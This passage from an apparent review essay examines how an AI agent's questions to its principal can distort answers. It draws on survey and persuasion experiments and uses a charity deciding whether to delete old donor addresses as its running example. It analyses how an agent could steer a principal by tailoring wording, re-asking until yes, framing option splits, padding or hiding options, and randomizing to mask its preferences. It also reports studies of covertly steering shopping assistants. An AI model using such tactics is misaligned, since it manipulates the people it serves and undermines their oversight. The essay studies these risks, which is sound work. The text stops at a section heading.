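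Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls with a total of 2,460 participants, on subjects such as taxes, energy and chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 other Americans and had most of them discuss one of these subjects with one of six AI models, while a control group chatted with a model about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the AI conversations too. The control group showed no such pattern, so it seems to have come from discussing the subject rather than from using a chatbot.

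The match was partial. In the polls on American politics, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but it hardly changed after the AI conversations. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

In using this standard, Hewitt and colleagues assume that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly for good reasons, such as new information and discussion. They also have to assume that another random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. They accept that no one can choose the experts or write the briefing materials without some point of view. Their standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and their data come only from Americans. An old poll also becomes a poor guide once the facts change.

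DeliberationBench is also a population measure. Kroner Dale and colleagues state their principle in terms of what a particular user would have experienced, but their main test compares averages. Suppose a deliberative poll raised average support for a proposal by 0.5 points. An AI that moved half its users up by 3 points and the other half down by 2 would match that result exactly. The researchers also found a positive association within subgroups defined by party and by initial opinion, but those results are averages too. A developer could use the benchmark as the researchers intend, to monitor a model across thousands of users, but the director could not use it to judge whether the question about postage was fair.

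### Departure from what the person would endorse

The remaining standard can use the director's own judgement. Suppose the director learns that the agent mentioned the postage but not archiving, and that deletion was the quickest way for the agent to finish. If they say, "I'd forgotten the postage, and I don't want those records anyway," the question helped. If they say, "You could have told me I could just stop writing to them," it distorted the answer. The question's wording and the director's original reply are the same in both cases, and the verdict depends on what this director cares about.

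Endorsement also handles two cases that informed reflection gets wrong. In the first, suppose the agent had invented a fine for holding old addresses and the director had archived them out of fear. The director would have made the same choice on reflection, but would object to the lie. Kroner Dale and colleagues admit a similar gap in their benchmark, since a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. In the second, the director who misread £2,000 as £20,000 would regret the answer but not object to the question.

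Endorsement is also fallible. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preference had been weak or uncertain. A director who hears about the wording a month after the deletion may approve of it just because the deletion is already done, so the agent should explain the wording before it deletes anything. "Are you happy with how I asked?" is itself a leading question. A director annoyed at having been steered might also reject a sensible decision.

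The best definition combines endorsement with a condition taken from informed reflection. A question distorts an answer if the answer depends on something about the asking that the person would reject as an influence once they knew about it and any important facts the questioner left out. People would usually accept the influence of a relevant new fact but not of a loaded word, since few would accept "you called them dead" as a reason for destroying records. A person's prior opinion is still evidence of whether the question distorted their answer. If the director has a written policy of keeping former donors and abandons it without learning anything new, the wording is a likely cause.

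Sometimes the director would endorse either answer, depending on how the conversation went. In that case, both answers are undistorted but unsettled. *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997) describes a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency that aimed both to help people give the best answers they could and to describe how definitive those answers were. The agent could likewise treat "delete them" as provisional, perhaps after checking whether it fits with other things the director has said, and propose archiving the addresses until the director is sure.

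## Experiments in which an AI asks the questions

An agent that talks the director through the 4,000 addresses may get a fuller answer than one that asks a single question. The conversation could also change what the director wants, or how carefully they check the agent's work afterwards. Since 2024, researchers have measured such effects in randomized experiments where an AI asks the questions. Most of these experiments come from survey research, where AI is attractive because it can follow up on thousands of people's answers at little cost.

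### Fuller answers and easy confirmations

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2024 experiment in which a chatbot questioned 1,800 Americans online about their job, their main news source, the economy and the country's most important problem. One group got no follow-up questions. In a second group, the chatbot could ask once per question for more detail or a more relevant answer. In the third, it sorted each answer into a category, such as an occupation, and asked the person whether the category was right.

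When the chatbot asked for detail, people's answers about national problems and the economy became more specific and more often included an explanation. The coders, who did not know which people had received follow-ups, found no change in the other qualities they rated, such as relevance and completeness. The chatbot asked for more after at least 96% of first answers, so the gain came from asking nearly everyone rather than from picking out vague answers.

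The follow-ups doubled the average length of the chat, from three minutes to six. They also worsened people's ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those ratings probably understate the burden, because people who gave up never gave any. The first request for detail raised the dropout rate by two or three percentage points, but later requests did not. The evidence on confirmation questions is less consistent. In the group that received them, 88 people dropped out, compared with 43 in the group without follow-ups, yet a question-by-question analysis found no increase.

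The confirmation questions had a more serious problem. Human coders later judged a sample of 100 answers per topic, and they agreed with the chatbot's categories less often than the respondents did:

| Topic | Proposed categories that respondents confirmed | Proposed categories that coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
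| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Main news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Coders put 10% to 40% of answers under "none of the above", while respondents chose that option less than 5% of the time. Barari and colleagues attribute this pattern to acquiescence, which Krosnick describes as the tendency to agree. Some of the gap may also come from coders' mistakes, since respondents know what they meant better than a coder does.

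If the coders were right about people's reasons for their view of the economy, a person's confirmation is weak evidence that the chatbot's category was correct. Suppose 67% of the categories were correct, as the coders' judgments imply, and people confirmed all of those. For the overall confirmation rate to reach 96%, they must also have confirmed 29 of every 33 wrong categories. A yes would then raise the chance that a category was correct only from 67% to 70%.

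The charity's agent asks the same kind of question when it writes "So you'd like them gone, correct?" In the survey, people who rejected a category often chose a similar one instead, so the chatbot was unlikely to misrepresent anyone badly. The agent cannot rely on this, because "delete" and "archive" are also similar categories but have very different results.

### Longer conversations

A longer conversation can reveal why people hold a view. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had people in Germany discuss migration with an AI, by voice or by typing, for an average of about ten minutes. The participants then answered standard survey questions on the same subject. Supporters of the Social Democrats and of the liberal Free Democrats gave fairly similar answers on an 11-point scale from easing immigration to restricting it, averaging 5.2 and about 6.5. But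 social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said about migration, compared with 9% for the Free Democrats' supporters.

This kind of information would be useful to the charity's agent. One director might want the addresses deleted to save postage, and another because the charity promised not to keep personal data longer than necessary. Archiving the addresses would satisfy only the first director.

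A large majority of those who finished the interview said that it captured their individual views better than the survey did. Yet many, especially those who had typed, preferred an ordinary survey for next time. Typed replies got shorter after about the tenth exchange. Wuttke and colleagues randomized 1,039 people, but only 571 remained in the analysis. About a quarter were excluded because the researchers could not match their interview to their survey, and others quit early, mostly people who had been told to speak rather than type. The favourable ratings therefore come from people who were willing and able to finish. Everyone did the interview before the survey, so we cannot tell from this study whether the interview changed their survey answers.

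Such results may not hold for a different model. In one pilot test, the team switched from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5, and the interviewer strayed from the subject and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long. They went back to GPT-4o for the study.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either an AI or one of two trained but non-expert people. All the interviewers followed the same interview guide about asking for help with academic work. The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the humans 14, and the AI's interviews produced 65% more text in a similar amount of time. The AI took about 3 seconds to write a question, compared with 39 for a human.

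The AI interviews produced more text because the AI asked more questions. Answers averaged 112 characters with the AI and 150 with the humans, although that difference could be due to chance. On a five-point scale, coders rated the answers' specificity at 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the humans, and the data are compatible with a true human advantage of up to 0.7 points. Five students skipped a total of 22 questions, and all five were talking to the AI. Guven and colleagues used a small model that runs on a researcher's own computer, so a leading model might have done better. They also discarded the AI's four interviews from the first day, when it malfunctioned.

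Researchers in these studies value additional text because they want to analyse it. A principal is unlikely to welcome 31 questions about a mailing list. If the principal stops reading closely after the tenth, the later answers may be worse than no answers.

### Explaining an answer can change it

Wuttke and colleagues could not measure how a conversation affects later answers, but Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, designed their experiment to do so. Between 6 and 11 December 2024, they asked 2,243 Americans whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for it. They randomly assigned people to five versions of the survey:

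- two closed questions, each with a seven-point list of answers
- the closed questions, each followed by "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- the closed questions, each followed by an AI asking about the person's reasons
- a conversation with the AI about each issue, followed by the closed question
- the conversations alone

Under its instructions, the AI could ask at most three follow-ups per issue and could not ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths. After questions about personality and politics, people answered the closed questions again. Austin and colleagues counted how many changed their answer. They also measured polarization as how much further each person's second answer was from the middle of the scale than their first. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" scored +1, and the reverse scored −1.

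Compared with people who answered only the closed questions, the results were:

| | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who changed their answer after the fixed "why" question | 6 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Extra people who changed their answer after the AI's questions | 13 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Average shift away from the middle after the fixed "why" question | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Average shift away from the middle after the AI's questions | 0.064 | 0.045 |

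The AI's questions polarized people slightly. The shift was 0.064 on a scale from −3 to 3, as if about 6 people in 100 had moved one step away from the middle and nobody else had moved. On immigration, the fixed question produced nearly the same shift, although the uncertainty range for that figure just includes zero. Being asked to justify a position may therefore matter more than who asks. People who say they favour something and are then asked why will mostly recall reasons for it, and on Zaller and Feldman's account those reasons are then more likely to come to mind when the question is asked again.

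The AI had a larger effect on how many people changed their answer at all. If the extra 13 people in 100 who did so on immigration each moved one step, about 10 away from the middle and 3 towards it, the average shift would be close to the one observed. Answers tended to move towards the extremes overall, but a prediction that a particular person would become more extreme would often be wrong. Austin and colleagues also tested whether the AI had a stronger effect on some kinds of people. Of 588 comparisons, 22 reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 29 or so expected by chance.

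Talking to the AI before answering raised support for letting immigrants stay by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, with a likely range of 0.13 to 0.57, but had no such effect on views of tariffs. The conversation may not be the only cause, because the people who had it also read an introduction to the closed question saying that they had now thought the issue through.

All of this happened even though the AI was instructed not to lead people. It followed that instruction in most interviews, but a check by another AI flagged about 1 in 20 in which the interviewer seemed to push back against someone's opinion. Those few interviews are unlikely to account for the polarization, although the average effect is small enough that they could in principle. The fixed "why" question had a similar effect, and it involved no pushback.

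The participants were discussing national policy, and their answers had no consequences for them. Still, the charity's agent could easily follow the same sequence. The director says, "Yes, delete them," and the agent asks why, to be sure. The director mentions the postage and the untidy list, and is now a little more committed to deleting. Asking "Why?" prompts the director to give only one side of the case, even though it seems like a neutral way to test a hasty answer.

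### Adaptive follow-ups and people's decisions

The AI in that experiment adapted its questions to each person, but it also asked more questions than the survey with one fixed "why". To find out whether adapting the questions is itself useful, researchers need to compare adaptive questions with a similar number of fixed follow-ups. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) made this comparison in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* by testing how well an AI could predict people's decisions.

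An AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions about different aspects of their psychology, then three to five follow-ups that quoted their own words and pursued whatever was unclear or revealing. Then the participants answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, many of them everyday versions of standard problems in moral psychology, such as how to divide money with someone else. Finally, 26 of them answered four follow-up questions that were the same for everyone. GPT-5 read the interviews and predicted each person's answers to the dilemmas.

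For those 26 people, its accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, and any advantage from adaptive questions is unlikely to exceed about four points. The interviews as a whole did not help either. For all 46 people, GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%.

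The comparison of follow-ups is weakened because the fixed questions came after the dilemmas, which might have influenced the replies, and produced about a quarter less text. But Su and colleagues also had another AI examine 453 wrong predictions to find out why they were wrong. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. In a separate check of 782 pairs of a person and a dilemma, the person's interview contained an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. No human reviewed these judgements, though an AI from a different company largely agreed with them.

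The adaptive follow-ups did help GPT-5 guess people's results on a popular personality test, raising its success rate from 33% to 54%. People had described their values and habits, but such descriptions rarely settle a particular dilemma, such as when someone who calls themselves loyal has to choose between a friend and an employer.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, found a similar result with consumers. They interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors. An AI interviewed 139 of them and asked follow-up questions, while 154 answered fixed questions without follow-ups. The researchers then used each interview to build a "digital twin", an AI model that predicts how that person will respond to advertisements. The interviews with follow-ups were longer and uncovered more customer needs, but the twins built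 from them were no more accurate than those built from the fixed interviews.

However, both kinds of twin predicted better than twins given only a person's age, income and similar facts. The interviews covered the same products and brand as the advertisements, whereas Su and colleagues asked about people's lives in general. When Deng and colleagues also gave a twin the person's response to one similar task, it predicted that person's ratings better. Both studies suggest that how closely a question relates to the decision matters more than whether an AI adapts the question.

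The agent should therefore not interview the director at length about their values and then decide for itself which addresses to keep. If the director says that loyalty matters to them, the agent still doesn't know whether to keep a volunteer who has never donated. Neither experiment tested adaptive follow-ups about the decision the agent is about to carry out, so these results are not evidence against asking "Does that include volunteers?" after the director has said to keep anyone who might still help.

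### Less checking after clarifying questions

AI assistants often ask *clarifying questions*, which fill a gap in a request before the assistant acts on it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the charity's situation, which examined how such questions affect the way people treat the assistant's reply. Each of the 180 participants worked with an AI assistant on three everyday tasks, such as choosing a car or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each reply, and the other half received the reply at once.

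Every task involved three smaller decisions, each with a strict requirement and a preference that the request left open. In one task, for example, someone needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have somebody else do it. The assistant's reply followed the stated preference, but in two of the three tasks it broke one of the strict requirements. It might recommend a lock for self-installation, as requested, that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the fault by comparing them with the reply.

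People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the replies unchanged, compared with 46% for those who had not. For faulty replies, the figures were 52% and 39%. Those who had answered questions also spent less time reading a reply before evaluating it, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. They read correct replies faster too, so overlooking faults doesn't fully explain the difference.

Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit. People who had stated their preferences accepted 76% of correct replies, compared with 61% in the other group, and they asked less often for changes based on personal taste. Personal taste also complicates the result for faulty replies, since someone might reject one because they wanted a different car, without noticing that the recommended car would arrive too late.

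The participants' written requests for changes help separate these reasons. Without clarifying questions, people turned down 61% of faulty replies and named the fault in 38%, which leaves 23% turned down for other reasons. With questions, they turned down 48% and named the fault in 30%, which leaves 18%. So about 8 points of the 13-point rise in acceptance come from people naming the fault less often, and about 5 from fewer other objections. The 8-point difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that people accepted more faulty replies after being questioned, but it doesn't establish that they became worse at finding faults overall.

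The evidence is stronger for the matters that the questions had touched. The assistant asked about two of the three smaller decisions in each task, and Zheng and colleagues placed one fault in a decision it had asked about and the other in a decision it had not. The results for faulty replies were:

| | No questions asked | Questions asked, fault in a matter they touched | Questions asked, fault elsewhere |
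|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole reply unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault | 38% | 23% | 37% |

When the fault concerned something the questions had not covered, people caught it about as often as those who had answered no questions, but they missed it more often when it concerned something they had discussed with the assistant. The differences between the second and third columns were all statistically significant.

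Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that answering a question about installation may make the whole matter feel settled, because in ordinary conversation people ask and answer questions until they think they understand each other well enough to go on. The other is that a paragraph that follows someone's stated preference may look right to them, so they scrutinize it less, whether or not anyone asked them a question. The experiment varied the questions and the personalized reply together, so it cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require additional groups, such as people who answer the questions but get a reply that ignores their answers, and people who get a reply that suits them without being asked.

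The participants' own ratings are consistent with either explanation. Those who had answered questions felt better understood by the assistant (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who had not) and saw less need to double-check its replies. Their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher. A developer who monitored only trust and satisfaction would see that users liked the feature but could miss the drop in checking.

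The same thing could happen at the charity without any slanted wording. Suppose the director has said that the charity must keep its records of past donations for the auditors. The agent asks whether to archive or delete the old contacts, and the director chooses to archive them. The agent then plans to move them to an archive that the software empties after 90 days. The director sees the word "archive", recognizes their own decision and approves the plan. The question was fair and the director answered it correctly, but asking it may have made the agent's mistake harder to catch.

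Traditional survey safeguards do not cover this risk, because a respondent rarely has to check what the interviewer does with the answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could run extra checks on the parts of its work it asked about, or prompt the person to compare those parts with their requirements. They did not test either remedy.

Their participants differed from a real principal in important ways. They sent a request that the researchers had written, with requirements that were not their own, and nobody bought a lock or a car. The director would probably remember the auditors better than a participant remembers an invented deadline, and has much more to lose. But the instructions told participants to compare each reply with the requirements, a reminder few principals get. The main differences in acceptance had p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04, which is moderate evidence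 from a single experiment.

### What the experiments have not tested

No study here combines the main features of an AI consulting its principal. In the interview studies, the AI wrote its own follow-up questions, but the answers went into a data file. In the experiment with clarifying questions, the answers shaped advice that people could accept or change. However, the researchers had chosen the questions in advance and described a benefit and a drawback of each option. An agent that improvises its questions may describe the options less evenly.

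The results are also averages over samples, so they don't show whether a particular director checks everything or stops reading at the first familiar word. The 90 people who answered clarifying questions each saw one faulty reply of each kind. About 54 of them accepted the one with a fault in a matter they had discussed, and about 39 accepted the other. The number who accepted exactly one of the two could be anywhere from 15 to 87. Even if we knew that number, we could not tell how many of those people the questions had influenced, because the two replies concerned different tasks.

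None of these experiments gave the AI anything to gain from a particular answer. The survey chatbots did not benefit from one opinion over another, and the shopping assistant could recommend either kind of installation equally well. Other researchers have told an AI to steer people towards an answer, but that instruction differs from an incentive acquired in training. The charity's agent may have an incentive to get a particular answer, since it may finish sooner if the director says "delete". An experiment on such an incentive would have to vary what the agent gains from each answer while leaving it free to word the question.

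## Steering an answer by choosing the next question

Su and colleagues found that *adaptive questioning*, choosing each question based on the answers so far, did little to help an AI predict people's decisions. An AI could also use it to influence those decisions. Survey research offers little evidence about this influence because interviewers work from a script. Even when a split ballot finds no average difference between two wordings, a questioner who can choose between them may strongly influence an individual.

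### Fitting the wording to the person

Suppose half of all charity heads would say yes with probability 0.7 if the agent asked about deleting "dead addresses" (wording A), and with probability 0.3 if it asked about deleting "quiet supporters" (wording B). The other half are the reverse, perhaps because the blunt word puts them on their guard. A split ballot would then produce the same marginal for both wordings:

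- wording A: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5
- wording B: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5

The researchers would report that the wording makes no difference, which is true of the sample as a whole. But an agent that knew which kind of person its principal was could choose the wording that gets a yes 70% of the time, or, if it preferred a no, the wording that gets a yes only 30% of the time.

The agent could learn from earlier requests which wording the principal responds to better. Suppose it once used wording A for a similar deletion and the principal said yes. There is now a 70% chance that this principal responds better to A, so using A again gets a yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the principal had said no, switching to B would also get a yes with probability 0.58. After nine such answers, the agent would judge the principal correctly about 90% of the time and get a yes 66%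 of the time. It could do this without planning to manipulate anyone, because an agent that kept the phrases that got a yes and dropped the ones that got a no would drift toward the same wording.

The example is extreme, because it needs people who react in opposite directions and an agent that can tell them apart. Evidence on persuasion suggests that tailoring usually adds little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which AI models tried to change the political views of 76,977 British adults. Some of the models had information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. On average, this added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on a 100-point scale, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. However, the models used the information to choose arguments, and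 they did not work with the same person for months. An agent that works with its principal for that long could find out which phrases they respond to.

### Asking again until the answer is yes

Suppose the director has a 20% chance of agreeing to the deletion each time the agent asks. If the answers are independent, the agent has a 67% chance of getting at least one yes in five attempts, because the chance of five refusals is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. A researcher who recorded all five answers would find one yes in five on average, but the agent stops asking at the first yes and deletes the addresses.

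Answers from one person are rarely independent. The director remembers having refused and may want to be consistent, and a good reason for refusing on Monday is usually still a good reason on Tuesday. How much this lowers the 67% depends on where the 20% comes from:

| What lies behind the 20% | Chance of at least one yes in five askings |
|---|---|
| Every director has a 20% chance each time | 67% |
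| Half have a 40% chance each time, the rest never agree | 46% |
| A quarter have an 80% chance each time, the rest never agree | 25% |
| Every director repeats their first answer | 20% |

In all four rows, asking repeatedly does not change anyone's mind. If it does, the result can fall outside this range. A director who gets tired of refusing might have a 20% chance of agreeing the first time, then 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, which would raise the chance of at least one yes to 84%. If irritation instead halved the director's chance of agreeing each time, from the same 20%, the chance of at least one yes would be 34%.

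Rewording the request probably makes the answers more independent. On Zaller and Feldman's account, a new wording brings different considerations to mind, so five versions give the director five partly independent chances to say yes. An agent may have a good reason to ask again, for example if it has just found former donors on the list. Without such a reason, asking again only makes the agent more likely to get the answer it wants by chance.

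### Dividing up the options

An agent can also steer without rewording or repeating anything, by choosing which options to set against each other. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, analyse this with a mathematical model. An assistant helps a user choose from a fixed list of options. It knows how much it would gain from each option but not how much the user would, and at first the user doesn't know either. The conversation then goes as follows:

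1. The assistant asks a question that divides the options into groups, such as "casual or fine dining?"
2. The user learns the average value of each group, but not the value of the options inside it, and picks the group with the highest average.
3. The assistant asks another question that divides the chosen group.
4. This continues until the user picks a group that contains a single option.

Suppose there are four things the charity could do with the old addresses. Deleting them is worth 3 to the director, giving them to another charity is worth 0, mailing them as before is worth 0, and archiving them is worth 5. The agent could begin in either of two ways:

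| First question | Average value of each group | What the director picks | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete them, or something else?" | 3 and 1.67 | Delete | Delete, worth 3 |
| "Get rid of the records, or hold on to them?" | 1.5 and 2.5 | Hold on to them | Archive, worth 5 |

In the second case, the agent still has to ask whether to mail the addresses or archive them, and the director picks 5 over 0. Both opening questions sound natural, and neither contains a false statement or a loaded word. An agent that would gain from deleting the addresses can get that outcome just by opening with the first question.

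The assistant cannot steer the user to an option worth less than the average of the original list. When a question splits a group, at least one part has an average as high as the whole group's, and the user picks the part with the highest average, so the average of what remains never falls. The director's average is (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, so no sequence of questions leads to either of the worthless options. But the assistant can reach any option worth at least the average with a single question, "this one, or something else?", because such an option is also worth at least the average of the others.

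The limit protects the director less than it seems to, because it depends on which options are listed. If the only options were deleting and archiving, the average would be 4 and the agent could not get the director to choose deletion. The two worthless options lower the average to 2, which lets the agent get the director to choose deletion. Banchio and colleagues keep the list fixed, but an agent that writes its own list could pad it with worthless options. It could also leave options out. Banchio and colleagues prove that if users know nothing about hidden options and will not leave, the assistant does best by showing only its own favourite. Hiding options does not benefit the assistant if users can judge what is missing and would go elsewhere to get it.

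Users in the model never regret an earlier choice, meaning that whatever they pick next is at least as good on average as any group they turned down. The director who chose deletion got 3 instead of a group averaging 1.67, so by this measure he or she would have no complaint, even though the rejected group included archiving. The principal's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the agent asked fair questions.

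### What the assistant needs to know

An assistant that knows what the user values needs only one question to get its best achievable result. Without that knowledge, it has to guess which option to propose first, and a wrong guess can prevent it from getting other options it prefers.

Suppose the agent gains 10 from each of the first three options and only 1 from archiving. It faces a different director, who values deleting the addresses at 0, giving them to another charity at 3, mailing them at 0 and archiving them at 8. If the agent first proposes giving them away, the director compares 3 with an average of 2.67 for the other options and accepts. If it first proposes deleting them, the director refuses. The three remaining options average 3.67, which is more than 3, so the director will no longer agree to give the addresses away. The conversation can then end only in archiving, which gives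 the agent 1 instead of 10.

For any fixed order of proposals, there is a user who defeats it like this, and the assistant may gain almost nothing compared with what it could have had. If the assistant picks one of its three favourites at random to propose first, it has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right one. Against this director, its average gain is 10/3 + 2/3 = 4, or 40% of what it could have got with full knowledge. Banchio and colleagues prove that, whatever the user's tastes, the best randomized policy secures on average more than 1/(*n* − 1) of the full-knowledge gain, where *n* is the number of options. With four options, that is more than a third.

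In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a fixed policy to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish. Some customers follow the recommendation and others ignore it. He concludes that a fully predictable algorithm is also fragile. An assistant can instead randomize among the options it prefers. Unlike a shuffle it cannot influence, this benefits the assistant and makes its preference harder for the principal to spot.

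### Users who look ahead

The steering works because the user picks the better average at each step and ignores what might come later. If the first director had refused to delete the addresses, they would have ended up with archiving whatever the agent asked next, since it is the only remaining option worth at least 1.67. But the director does not know that, and the group could have contained three options worth 1.67 each, which would have made deleting the better choice. Even a user who thinks ahead might therefore sensibly choose deleting, which is worth 3.

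People can also judge a group by its best member instead of its average. "Hold on to them" may immediately make the director think of archiving, because that is what they want. A director who always picked the group containing their favourite option would end up archiving the addresses under any sequence of questions, and the agent could not steer the answer. The users in the model can't do this because they can't look inside a group. That is realistic for someone searching through thousands of restaurants, but much less so for a director choosing among four ways of handling a mailing list, which would fit in one message.

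Real users may also be easier to steer than the model assumes. A tired director may see "something else" as more work and give it no value. The director may then choose any option with some value, even one below the average, and the limit no longer holds. Banchio and colleagues describe their paper as a theoretical exercise and did not test the model on people.

### A shopping assistant with a favourite

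The assistant in the model influences users only through questions, which determine what they compare or think about. It makes no claims about the options. Experiments with real users have mostly mixed questions and claims.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, January 2024) reports an early experiment in which 528 people in Britain talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers had instructed the assistant to steer half of the participants subtly towards one book and half towards the other, without lying. The share choosing a given book was 36 percentage points higher when the assistant favoured it, and 39% of participants did not notice the assistant's attempt to influence them. Those who did notice also tended to choose the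 book it favoured.

The assistant had instructions to begin with open questions about the person's taste, and then present the favoured book as a match for whatever they said. One participant liked fantasy and crime, which fitted the other book better. The assistant responded with a leading question, asking whether it wasn't always exciting to try something outside one's usual genres. The participant agreed, and the assistant then cited this adventurous spirit as a reason to choose the favoured book.

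The assistant also praised the favoured book and mentioned it about 15 times per conversation, compared with about 9 for the other, so we can't tell how much of the 36-point difference came from its questions. The experiment had no neutral assistant for comparison. Werner and colleagues assume that a neutral assistant's result would fall between the other two. If it fell exactly halfway, each instruction moved choices by 18 points, but one book may have been much easier to promote. The participants did not buy anything, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

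Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, provide a better separation. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 books, using either a search page or one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked one in five of the books on offer as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The results were:

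| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people and hide the attempt | 40.7% |

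Controlling the order added about 7 points to what chance would produce, and the instruction to persuade added another 34. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from how the chatbot described the books. It added caveats to the other books, described them briefly and flatly, and wrote 67 more words on average about the sponsored ones. Sponsored books were chosen most often in the conversations where the chatbot did most to play down the alternatives. The chatbot decided when to do this, so the association does not prove that it caused the choices. But it suggests that an agent which describes deletion in a paragraph and archiving in three words could have a large influence without making a false claim.

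The neutral chatbot controlled which book came first, but it did not divide up the options or choose its questions to lead people to a sponsored book. Its 26.8% therefore does not measure how well questions can steer people.

### Dialogue compared with fixed messages

If choosing the next question matters, a conversation should change people's minds more than a fixed text does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with 200-word messages written by the same model. The conversations were more persuasive by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. But they lasted nine minutes on average and let the model say far more, so the gain may not have come from adapting to the person.

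Other results from these experiments suggest that factual claims help explain the advantage of conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, and the most successful was to supply facts and evidence. Across the strategies, each extra claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. A strategy called deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's views at length and then argues, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The number of claims may not explain all of the advantage. At 0.3 points each, it would take about ten extra claims to produce 3 points, and the average conversation contained only 5.6. Answering a person's particular objection might account for some of the rest.

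Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, come closest to testing questions alone. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 Americans) or on politics in schools (1,819). Some people read a single message, either general or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 gave arguments, and another group had a six-turn *motivational interview*, a counselling technique in which the questioner helps people find their own reasons to change. For these interviews, they told GPT-4 to rely on questions and on reflecting back what people said, and not to introduce new arguments.

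Argyle and colleagues expected the motivational interview to work best, but it often had the weakest effect. On immigration, they could not distinguish its effect from that of a chat about board games. The other approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and arguing in conversation was no more effective than a single general message. The experiment was large enough to detect an advantage the size of the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The most likely reasons for the different results are that the conversations in Argyle's experiment lasted a few minutes at most and used an older model, though the two teams also studied different countries and issues.

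The *motivational interviews* in this experiment don't test questions alone, because they also include summaries of people's remarks, which can be slanted. Persuasion was also difficult because most people already held a view on immigration and GPT-4 was trying to move them away from it. A director who has never thought about old addresses has no existing view on them, and so may be easier to steer.

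*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports a smaller gap between questions and arguments. Probing questions were among the AI's most common moves in its debates with people, and 45% of them were associated with a change of stance, compared with 50% for logical arguments. But these figures cover only 73 people who said they had changed their opinion. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether the questions caused any of the changes.

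On this evidence, claims influence opinions and purchases more than questions do. But the experiments don't show that questions are harmless, because none of them had an AI choose how to divide the options, reword a request after a refusal, or learn over many requests which phrases work on one person. Influence through questions is also harder to check, because a question such as "Delete them, or something else?" is neither true nor false and so can't be rated for accuracy, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with 466,769 claims.

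### When the principal adapts too

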